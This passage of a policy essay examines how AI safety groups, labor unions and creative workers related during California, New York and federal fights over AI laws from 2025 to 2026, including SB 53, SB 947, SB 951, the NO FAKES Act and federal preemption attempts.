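SB 53 has no worker provision, but it gives unions a role in planning CalCompute, a computing cluster. The law sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, if the legislature funds it, and the Speaker of the Assembly fills three of the seats with representatives of unions whose members AI affects. The consortium must consider how the cluster could give priority to hiring current public employees. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025) put access to computing power ahead of safety requirements when describing the bill. The September amendments kept the CalCompute clause and removed the audits. This doesn't show that economic provisions crowded out safety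 ones, because the Chamber of Commerce coalition's objections that the staff quoted did not include CalCompute, so Wiener had no need to give it up.

### SB 7 and the governor's second veto

SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, was a bill by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney to regulate automated decision systems. These are software programs that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace a person's judgment. A warehouse might use one to rank packers by speed, or a delivery app might use one to decide which drivers to drop.

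The bill covered all public and private employers in the state, regardless of size, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) lists its main duties. The bill required employers to notify workers in writing at least 30 days before using such software for decisions about their jobs. Employers could not rely solely on the software to discipline or fire someone, and if they relied mainly on it, a person had to review the result along with other evidence. Workers could ask for a year of the data behind a decision to discipline or fire them. Employers could not use customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions.

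The Assembly weakened SB 7 before passing it, dropping duties on software vendors, the right to appeal a decision and the right of workers to sue. It passed SB 7 by 45–17 and SB 53 by 45–7 within about two days of each other.

SB 7 drew much broader opposition than SB 53, the frontier-model bill. The Senate's analysts listed 69 organizations against SB 7 and eight against SB 53, with five on both lists. SB 7's opponents included hospitals, grocers, winegrape growers, counties, apartment owners, dozens of local chambers of commerce and Uber. No frontier developer opposed SB 7 under its own name.

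Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025. In his veto message, which did not mention SB 53, he wrote that the bill placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most harmless tools, and that customer ratings could help employers reward good workers. He also wanted to see how upcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would work before adding new ones.

### The workplace laws of 2026

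McNerney and the federation rewrote the bill around the veto message. SB 947 did not require employers to notify workers before using the software or to tell job applicants about it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* calls the bill significantly narrower than SB 7. Employer groups disagreed, complaining that it undid many of the concessions they had won the year before, and they also had a point. The version that reached the Senate floor in May again let workers sue and prohibited employers from making job decisions with software that predicts workers' behavior, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026).

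The signed law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), contains neither of those clauses. It covers public and private employers of any size from July 1, 2027, but not their independent contractors. Employers still may not rely solely on software to discipline or fire someone. If they rely mainly on it, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop the software's output if that person cannot. In May the bill called for an independent investigation, but under the final text the reviewer may use the same data as the software. A manager could apparently check a packer's low score against the scanner records that produced it.

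The penalty is $500 per violation, and the state's labor commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces the law. In a lawsuit, once someone shows that an employer used the software to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it complied with the law or did not rely mainly on the software. A union can waive the law in a contract that provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

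SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, adds to California's layoff notice rules, which already required sites with at least 75 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Under the bill's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), employers must also state in the notice when AI or other automation is a substantial cause. They must give the number and type of jobs lost, the work the technology will take over and the kind of system involved. The state must publish summaries of these notices.

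Earlier versions of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), were much stronger. They required 90 days' notice for layoffs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, gave workers at larger employers a right to bid first on other jobs there, and made employers who broke the notice rule owe back pay. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for the existing law's 60 days and 75-employee threshold, and for coverage of employees only, and the signed version has all three. County governments, which in August still opposed the bill unless it left out public agencies (RCRC's *Bill of the Week*, 2026), also got most of what they wanted, since the final definition of an employer no longer lists them.

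In the last days of the session in late August, the legislature made its most important cut to SB 951, removing a requirement that employers tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. It replaced the requirement with a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. A company that stops recruiting junior staff never has to send a layoff notice, so the new public data won't show the slower hiring that the payroll evidence on young workers points to.

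The other three laws that Newsom signed that day are narrower. The federation sponsored two of them, and the California Nurses Association sponsored the third, AB 1979.

| Bill | Outcome | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents |
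| SB 7 | Vetoed October 2025 | All public and private employers | Tell workers about decision software; have a person review firings |
| SB 947 | Signed September 30, 2026 | All public and private employers | Have a person corroborate discipline or firing based mainly on software |
| SB 951 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Business sites with 75 or more employees | Identify AI-related job losses in mass-layoff notices |
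| AB 1331 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Employers | Do not monitor workers in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Employers | Do not use AI to read workers' emotions or collect their neural data |
| AB 1979 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Health care providers | Leave clinical decisions to licensed professionals |

Newsom had other reasons to sign in 2026 besides the narrower wording. In May he called for an overhaul of economic policy to deal with job losses from AI, and two days later he ordered state agencies to study the problem and recommend changes to the layoff-notice law. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the order commissioned studies without giving workers any new power. Unions also pressed him publicly around Labor Day, including at a rally in San Francisco, as CBS News reported in *California labor unions urge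 Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026). In a statement published by the California Federation of Labor Unions, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said that the bills became law despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign".

### Whether safety groups returned the favor

The Senate's list of more than 50 supporters of SB 7 includes no AI safety groups, although Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others backed SB 53. Five organizations are on the Senate lists for both bills: the state labor federation, SEIU California, the California Democratic Party, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, and TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality.

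The spring 2026 supporter lists for SB 947 and SB 951 have the same gap. Unions dominate both, and other supporters include TechEquity Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Even Economic Security California Action, the SB 53 sponsor with the most obvious interest in workers, is on neither list. Safety groups may have helped informally or joined later in the session, but registering support would have taken very little effort.

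Safety groups had some reason to stay out of the debate over SB 947. Supporting it meant siding against cities, school administrators, farmers and truckers, whose goodwill, or at least indifference, the groups might want for the next safety bill. The unions did not face quite the same problem with SB 53, because few of the employers they usually deal with had to comply with it.

The federation borrowed the safety movement's vocabulary in its argument for SB 951, writing that AI "poses an existential threat to human workers, government revenue, and society". It meant mass unemployment, and it cited Anthropic's figures on how often people use Claude to automate tasks. Anthropic was a leading supporter of SB 53, so the unions treated the company as an ally on catastrophes while using its figures as evidence of the threat to jobs.

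### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier-model bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the California committee's staff compared it with SB 53. Both bills required a safety framework and incident reports, and they defined the risks similarly. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's gave them 15 days. New York's fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only California's bill required public reports on each new model.

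Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The bill had no clause on layoffs or workplace software that anyone could have traded for those fines, so the amendments are poor evidence for crowding out. They also don't show whether an alliance would have helped, because a legislature can pass a bill like this with or without labor's support. Only letters and lobbying records could establish how much New York's unions did for the bill, or whether safety groups worked for the unions' bills there.

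### What separate bills avoid and what they cost

California lawmakers addressed AI developers in SB 53 and employers in SB 7, so negotiators could not trade a safety duty for a worker protection within one bill. After industry objected to SB 53, legislators dropped its audit requirement and cut most of its maximum fine. In separate negotiations, they removed the right to sue privately from SB 7. A combined bill would have drawn opposition from the employers who fought SB 7, and the governor, who vetoed SB 7, might have vetoed the combined bill too.

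Newsom seems to have weighed each AI bill mainly against the opposition to it. After he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 7 in 2025, each bill's author returned the next year with a narrower version that answered the veto message, and he signed it. Separate bills can still compete for the governor's signature, because a governor who wants to look balanced might prefer to approve one kind of AI regulation at a time. Newsom signed the actors' bills the same year he vetoed SB 1047, and he signed the 2025 safety bill two weeks before vetoing SB 7, the workplace bill. But his reasons for vetoing SB 7 were specific to that bill, and in 2026 he signed five workplace bills in one day.

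Competition for the unions' time is more plausible. The federation sponsored SB 7 in 2025 and four of the bills Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. Sponsoring a bill can take much more work than supporting someone else's, because a sponsor has to find witnesses, negotiate amendments and count votes. Representatives of the federation and the Teamsters testified for SB 947 beside McNerney at a 2026 hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript.

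SB 53 probably did not need union support to pass. The unions could have made a difference in the first week of September 2025, when the bill still included the audits and the $10 million fine that the companies wanted removed. The federation has more influence with Democratic legislators than any safety group. But its own bill, SB 7, was days from its final votes and faced dozens of opponents, so the federation had good reason to use its influence there.

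## Creative workers after SB 1047

In October 2025, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA thanked Governor Newsom for SB 683, which lets courts order the removal of an unauthorized replica of someone's voice or likeness while a lawsuit is pending. Sean Astin, by then the union's president, called the law a clear statement that California "stands with performers against A.I. abuse", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*. Newsom had recently signed SB 53, for which the union had not registered support.

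Since 2024, performers, writers and musicians have mostly wanted AI laws that require companies to ask before copying a voice or face, or training a model on a script, song or film, and to pay them if they agree. Actors also want limits on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular person. Consent rules do not help with these characters because there is no original person to ask for permission.

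### From the 2023 strikes to the 2026 contracts

The unions first pursued these demands in contract negotiations. The Writers Guild went on strike for 148 days from May 2, 2023, and SAG-AFTRA joined it that summer. Under the writers' settlement, a writer may use AI software if the studio agrees, but the studio may not require it. AI-written text also cannot count as source material, which could have reduced a human writer's credit and fee. The actors won consent and pay rules for digital replicas. They struck again in 2024, against video game companies, and the Los Angeles Times quoted their union calling AI an "existential threat", meaning a threat to its members' livelihoods.

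The actors' 2025 contract for commercials went further. By SAG-AFTRA's account, it bars advertisers from training AI on performers' data without consent and sets fees that remove the economic advantage of using synthetic performers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a producer who uses a synthetic performer in a commercial with at least one human in a leading on-camera role owes one and a half session fees (the basic payment for a day's work), plus pension and health contributions.

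Both unions signed four-year deals with the studios in 2026, a year longer than usual. The writers kept all their 2023 gains. According to the WGA's summary, a studio must now also tell the Guild in writing if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The Guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any pay for the writers, but the summary mentions no right to block it. About 90 percent of voters approved the writers' contract. Screen Daily reported that 4,738 members voted, compared with about 9,000 after the 2023 strike.

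In the actors' contract, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it would bring "significant additional value" to the production. The contract also prohibits studios from replacing strikers with their replicas and requires an "articulable business reason" for scanning a performer, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The statement of intent sounds weak because a studio could probably find value in almost anything that saves money. Union leaders told reporters that an arbitration clause would limit synthetic performers to a few edge cases, according to RedShark News. Whether they are right depends on how arbitrators interpret "significant." Members ratified the deal with 91.4 percent in favor.

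All of these terms bind studios and advertisers. Frontier developers are not parties to the contracts, so a union can get a studio to promise not to scan an actor without reason and still have no say over what OpenAI trains on. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, said in January 2026 that bargaining with the studios would solve important problems, but that the bigger one was how the technology industry was releasing AI to everyone. He was speaking with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who published the conversation as *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community* (2026).

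### The NO FAKES Act

The main federal bill on replicas is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act, or NO FAKES Act. It would give everyone, famous or not, a federal intellectual property right in their voice and likeness. People and companies would be liable for producing or distributing a replica without consent, according to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). Online platforms would also have to take down unlicensed replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

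The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act without opposition on June 18, 2026. Its leading sponsors are Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which already has its own voice-protection law, the ELVIS Act. The music business did much of the public campaigning. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, credited the vote to two years of advocacy by its members, and IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) quoted the head of the record labels' trade association in support of the bill.

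On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, although he had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee. He raised free speech concerns, including whether the law might cover satire or AI-generated videos like those President Trump shares. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". An earlier attempt to include it in a package with federal preemption and children's online safety had failed, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

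Like California's replica laws, the NO FAKES Act contains no catastrophic-risk provision, and its natural supporters are people who earn money from their voice or face. A safety group might still support it out of concern about deepfakes. Encode has the most obvious reason to, because it works on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk.

There is little sign that it hurt performers either. Their bill had bipartisan sponsors and a unanimous committee vote, but Cruz blocked it in the same way he had blocked another bill the day before, which Raw Story described as an AI safety bill.

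### Copyright in training data

While the NO FAKES Act covers what a model produces, copyright campaigns deal with the material that goes into it, and they unite workers with some of the companies that employ them. Hypebot's *Human Artistry Campaign offers a positive roadmap for AI development* described an alliance of 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO, the record labels and Major League Baseball, behind seven principles for AI that supports human artistry without replacing it. Britain has a similar alliance of publishers, musicians, photographers and unions. STM's *Creative Rights In AI Coalition* lists its principles as a market for licenses, control and transparency for creators, and growth in both the creative and the technology sectors. The members of both alliances represent creators and rights holders rather than safety groups, and the British principles do not include catastrophic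 risk.

American campaigners complain that AI companies took creative work first and left its owners to object later. When OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in 2025 with an "opt-out" model, SAG-AFTRA responded that "opt-out isn't consent", according to TheWrap. In a July 2025 column, Gordon-Levitt called training on creative work without permission a "clear case of theft", as Deseret News (2025) reported. That December he backed AB 412, a California bill that would make AI companies disclose what data they had used to build their models, and titled his post about it in *Joe's Journal* "AI companies are robbing everyone".

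Unlike publishers and record labels, creative workers often don't own the copyright to their work. During the 2023 strike, the Writers Guild argued that copyright was meant to protect authors from theft, and that policymakers should not think only about the corporations that employ them. The screenwriter John August, who spoke for the Guild, published the remarks. Kwan told Gordon-Levitt that studios own most of his copyrights. Hundreds of people contribute to a film but a license fee goes to the film's owner, so he asked what would happen to the cinematographers, costume designers and gaffers (lighting chiefs).

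Gordon-Levitt agreed this was a real problem. He said film workers signed away their rights before anyone imagined that a company could feed their work into software and put them out of a job, and that there should probably be legislation to address this. The writers' new right to discuss training licenses is a start, but it covers only writers under a union contract.

### The Creators Coalition on AI

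Kwan, Gordon-Levitt and others announced the Creators Coalition on AI on December 16, 2025. It recruits YouTubers and podcasters as well as film workers, and Kwan also wants studio executives to join. He said one of its first acts was to bring the leaders of the actors', writers' and directors' guilds together with the Teamsters and IATSE, the film crews' union. By January thousands of people had added their names, but volunteers were still doing all the work.

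The coalition works on copyright, jobs, guardrails against deepfakes and other misuse, and the protection of human creativity. On jobs, Kwan suggested a tax on automation to pay for retraining and for workers who have to change careers. He hoped for partners in other industries and named teachers, doctors and truck drivers. Catastrophic risk is not one of the four subjects, and neither man mentioned a role for safety groups.

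Kwan still clearly cares about it. He produced *The AI Doc*, a documentary that was about to open at the Sundance film festival, and he told Gordon-Levitt that companies and countries were in an arms race for AI supremacy that called for global coordination, but he did not ask the coalition to adopt that as a demand. He wanted voice actors and visual-effects artists to be included when studios decide how to use AI, and he thought that asking for a complete ban on generative AI would get them "laughed out of the rooms". A narrow agenda makes sense for a group whose influence depends on studios and agencies being willing to talk to it, but it leaves out the issue that safety campaigners care most about.

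### Artists who signed against superintelligence

Some of the same people had already signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes a much more drastic demand. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that it is safe. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute launched the campaign on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Besides Gordon-Levitt and Kwan, the signers included the actor Stephen Fry and the musicians Kate Bush, will.i.am and Grimes, according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*.

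This is the only effort here whose demand is about catastrophic risk, and a safety group organized it. The sentence that creators signed doesn't mention wages, copyright or likenesses, but the introduction above it uses an economic argument. Its list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with potential human extinction, so someone worried mainly about work could sign without putting extinction first.

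The Center for AI Safety called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. The total has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The artists signed as individuals and offered their audiences, without committing a union's lobbyists or money. The institute's press release named Fry and Gordon-Levitt beside Nobel laureates in its opening lines, and its campaign toolkit gives supporters a ready-made post inviting people to "Join Joseph".

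Other safety groups pay for that kind of attention. ControlAI, which campaigns about extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Paying for videos is a sensible way to reach people, but it doesn't make YouTubers allies in the way SAG-AFTRA was an ally on SB 1047.

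### Gordon-Levitt's two arguments

Gordon-Levitt has campaigned in both settings. His wife used to be on OpenAI's board (Fortune, 2025), so he has probably heard more about the safety debate than most actors have. In a video explaining why he signed the superintelligence statement, he asked why companies couldn't build one tool to help cure diseases and another to help with national security, instead of "one big product that does everything". He answered that the big product would make more money, and predicted that it would imitate people, "seduce your kids", spread falsehoods and undermine democracy. He did not talk about losing control of AI or about extinction in the remarks TheWrap quoted, although he did want proof of safety before anyone built superintelligence.

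Two months later, in *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI* (2025), he said the threat to creators came from the companies' unethical business practices and called the technology "super exciting". In January, Kwan said the real divide was between people who want to move fast and break things and people who want to slow down and get it right. Gordon-Levitt replied that he usually bristles at the idea of slowing down, and that society should go fast while steering. He asked for consent, compensation, controls and transparency for everyone whose data goes into a model. Without them, he said, four or five AI companies would own the digital world like kings.

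He can hold both positions because he separates useful tools, which he wants people to build quickly, from superintelligence, which he wants stopped until it is safe and the public agrees. That distinction may be hard to write into law because some companies that sell creative tools are also trying to build superintelligence. He blames the same companies and the same motive in both campaigns, which probably makes it easy for him to move between them. He had given catastrophe a higher priority in the essay he wrote with Mark Ruffalo after the SB 1047 veto.

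Gordon-Levitt also disagrees with much of the safety movement about the arms race. Campaigners who want a halt usually worry that no company or country will stop unless the others do. He called the geopolitical race "a bit of sleight of hand", an excuse for businesses to make money and gather power. If he is right, domestic laws on companies would achieve most of what these campaigners want, and a treaty would matter much less.

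Three months after signing the superintelligence statement, which calls for a prohibition, Kwan said that "full-on bans never work on any technology". He was answering a question about banning generative AI in film, which differs from banning superintelligence, a technology that does not exist yet. But opponents of the statement could still quote him.

### Whether property claims slow AI down

A safety campaigner could support the copyright fight to give governments more time to prepare, since training would cost more and take longer if developers had to ask and pay for everything they train on. Kwan offered some evidence for this when he discussed a small company, run by coalition members, that builds its models entirely from licensed material. He said licensing makes the technology "slower and maybe not as good".

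The people making the property claims mostly don't ask for a slowdown, though. The British coalition presents copyright protection as a way to help the technology sector grow. Gordon-Levitt wants a market in which AI companies compete to pay for human work. His favorite example is YouTube, which splits advertising revenue with the people who make its videos. He would like Google to trace each AI-generated video back to the human videos that shaped it and share the money accordingly. Creators would then earn more as people used the models more, which would give them a financial reason to oppose limits on AI.

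Kwan expects executives and copyright owners to settle the copyright dispute among themselves because it affects their profits. He expects everyone to then call the result ethical and creators to lose their energy and leverage, so he wants jobs and deepfake guardrails negotiated at the same time. This resembles the crowding-out argument, except that Kwan fears losing protections for workers and the public, while Leicht fears losing attention to existential risk. Both think that settling the most popular demand can end the coalition's interest in the rest.

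The effect on AI development depends on whether creators get a right to refuse or only a right to payment. If enough creators refuse, developers have less to train on. A fee changes who gets the money, and it could help the richest companies by pricing out smaller ones. Under existing contracts, performers in commercials can refuse to let advertisers train AI on their data, while the writers' contract gives the Guild notice of a license and a chance to discuss it.

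Refusing to license films and songs would probably do little to limit a model's skill at biology or hacking, which depends more on scientific papers and computer code. STM, which published the British coalition's principles, represents scientific publishers, and their refusal to license could affect dangerous abilities more than anything the actors' union does. But they intend to sell licenses, since their stated aim is a "dynamic licensing market".

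The demands creators have made so far better support the claim that property rights redistribute AI's proceeds than the claim that these rights slow AI down. AB 412 is a partial exception, because it concerns disclosure before payment. Safety regulators would also like to know what went into a model, and a company required to keep those records for songwriters could show them to regulators too.

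## The fight over federal preemption

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind AI developers, but Congress can override them. Between the spring of 2025 and the summer of 2026, members of Congress tried three times to override state AI laws. Safety groups, unions, musicians, child-safety campaigners and populist Republicans defeated the first two attempts, which offered them almost nothing in return. Most of these groups also rejected the third, which would have introduced federal audits of the companies that build the most powerful models.

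### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on AI and automated decision systems. Senate rules keep most non-budget matters out of such bills, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to funding. States would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to keep their share of a $42 billion broadband program, according to the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, led the effort. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen supported it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*.

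Unions objected early. On June 18, 33 labor organizations sent senators a letter, published by the AFL-CIO (2025), listing harms by occupation. They wrote that secret algorithms were assigning nurses their shifts and patients, employers were monitoring warehouse workers in bathrooms, and generative AI was taking the work and likenesses of journalists, film crews and performers. The signers included SAG-AFTRA, the musicians' union, and building trades unions such as the electricians, ironworkers and boilermakers. The letter does not mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning that it is hard to predict what AI will be able to do next year, let alone in ten years.

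An earlier coalition letter, which the advocacy group Demand Progress publicized in May, did connect economic and catastrophic worries. It warned of abuses ranging from "pocketbook harms to working families" to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American Federation of Musicians, the American Federation of Teachers and a union of Google workers signed it. Both worries supported the same demand, so the signers did not have to rank them.

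Safety groups used their allies' issues to argue against preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined child-safety organizations in a petition, with more than 60,000 signatures, urging the Senate to let states enforce their AI safety laws. In Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, ARI president Brad Carson listed the laws at risk as transparency requirements, rules for young people online, and protections for artists and creators.

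Opposition from the right mattered most, because Republicans could pass the bill without any Democratic votes. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation recalled in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wanted to "burn this proposal to the ground". Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, organized fellow Republican governors against the ban. The activist Mike Davis attacked an "AI amnesty" for Big Tech on Steve Bannon's show and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*.

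### Blackburn and the ELVIS Act

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws would have put Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) in doubt. The act restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Country musicians and record companies had campaigned for it, and Governor Bill Lee signed it in March 2024, according to Nashville Scene. In June 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the state's attorney general appeared with their Democratic counterparts from Washington State to argue against the moratorium.

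On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years instead of ten and would exempt state rules on child safety and creators' likenesses. She accepted partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, citing Politico.

The exemptions protected a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That night LawAI, a legal research group that works on AI risk, published an analysis arguing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day. Cruz would not remove the burden language, and by late Monday Blackburn had abandoned the deal. IAPP's *A view from DC* traced her change of mind to a letter in which 130 organizations argued that the text might not protect child-safety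 laws. Bannon and Davis had also reportedly been calling her office.

The Senate struck the moratorium early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting to remove his own proposal. IAPP reported that Blackburn told colleagues Congress had failed to pass the NO FAKES Act and other technology bills while the states had acted. Hours later the rest of the bill passed 51–50 on Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. With so thin a margin, party leaders probably did not want to fight their own members over one clause.

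The safety movement came close to losing, despite the lopsided vote. Sunday's deal would have let Tennessee protect its singers while freezing state laws on catastrophic risk until 2030. The online commentary *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, written from a safety point of view, noted that the compromise "still outright bans anything that would help where it counts." This was the closest the moratorium fight came to creators' concerns crowding out safety concerns, since a creators' clause had survived the negotiation and nobody had bargained for the catastrophic-risk laws. The deal failed because the protected groups' lawyers, working with the safety movement's lawyers, found that the protection was weak.

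The same week, Transformer's editor gave Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI much of the credit for changing Blackburn's mind, but he called the moratorium's defeat a victory for anti-tech groups more than for AI safety. He bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047.

Even so, the safety movement gained a great deal from the moratorium's defeat. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and under the moratorium California would have had to choose between enforcing that law and taking federal broadband money. The defeat helped the movement more than anything the actors' union achieved for SB 1047. It is less clear how much unions contributed. The Republicans who rebelled were hearing from governors, parents, Bannon and the music business, who all have more influence with them than unions do.

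The victory had a downside for creators. IAPP reported that congressional leaders resented Blackburn's reversal and that the NO FAKES Act and the Kids Online Safety Act had become much less likely to advance. Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act on the Senate floor fifteen months later, but he cited free speech.

### The defense bill and the executive order

On November 20, 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) calls this a last-minute attempt. According to Anton Leicht, the super PAC network Leading the Future was spending $10 million on a three-week campaign for preemption.

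The old alliance quickly re-formed. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to Congress that preemption would bring work in most states to "a screeching halt" and roll back protections workers already had. House Democrats, in a letter posted by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), cited deepfakes, scams, biased software and dangers to children. A letter from whistleblower advocates, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), made one of the few arguments in the campaign that was directly about catastrophe. It defended SB 53 because the law protects employees who report a risk of mass casualties even when their company has broken no law.

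The defense bill came out on December 7 without the preemption provision. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to a coalition ranging from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, and noted that Republican leaders had twice asked for preemption without offering a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

In November, Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", and in December he acted without Congress, signing an executive order on a national policy framework for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it cannot repeal them, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht read the leaked draft of the order as a way to push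 Congress into acting. Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, thought preemption would need a bipartisan compromise.

### What the Great American AI Act offered

Such a compromise appeared on June 4, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back preemption and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She had called the 2025 moratorium "morally bankrupt", but said her approach changed after Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Their Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, released for comment before formal introduction, and two other Democrats and two other Republicans supported it.

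Its first title is about catastrophic risk, and parts of it copy SB 53 almost word for word. The draft keeps that law's revenue threshold, its published safety frameworks and its deadlines for reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out what would be new:

- Large developers would have to hire independent auditors, licensed by the federal government, to check whether they follow their own frameworks and whether those frameworks reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
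- Fines could reach $1 million per day, where SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, would get a legal mandate and up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It currently receives $15 million.

Wiener had removed audits from SB 53 in its last weeks. Illinois lawmakers included them in SB 315, a frontier-model bill they passed in May 2026, but Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher, doubted that a state could make them work. The companies would choose and pay their own auditors, who would compete to be the least troublesome, and Illinois had given no agency explicit power to write rules against this. Under the federal draft, CAISI could set standards for auditors and revoke their licenses. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework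 for frontier safety yet proposed.

He also found gaps in the draft. It did not make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. Its whistleblower clause was weaker than SB 53's because it protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a grave danger that was legal. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix both problems.

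The draft also had provisions for workers. Employers would have to say in federal mass-layoff notices when AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses, much as California's SB 951 would require after September. The Labor Department would forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, run a research hub, and study an assistance program for displaced workers. Unions would have received information and studies, but the summary includes no limits on layoffs, surveillance or automated firing.

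In exchange, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, such as labor and copyright law, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the federal rules would replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill. Two California measures would lose force with no federal equivalent. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which matters to writers and musicians who want to know whether a company used their work. Part of SB 942 requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video.

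The main legal dispute was how many other state laws the draft would preempt. Trahan's office distinguished between building a model and deploying it. Critics replied that a company often has to change a model's training to change its behavior, so a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child can become a rule about development. Bullock expected courts to look at what a law does rather than how legislators describe it. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. On this reading, the draft would preempt parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might preempt state laws on children's chatbots. Bullock was more troubled that it would stop states from passing stronger laws in the following three years. He thought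 the draft as written would do more harm than good.

### Who refused

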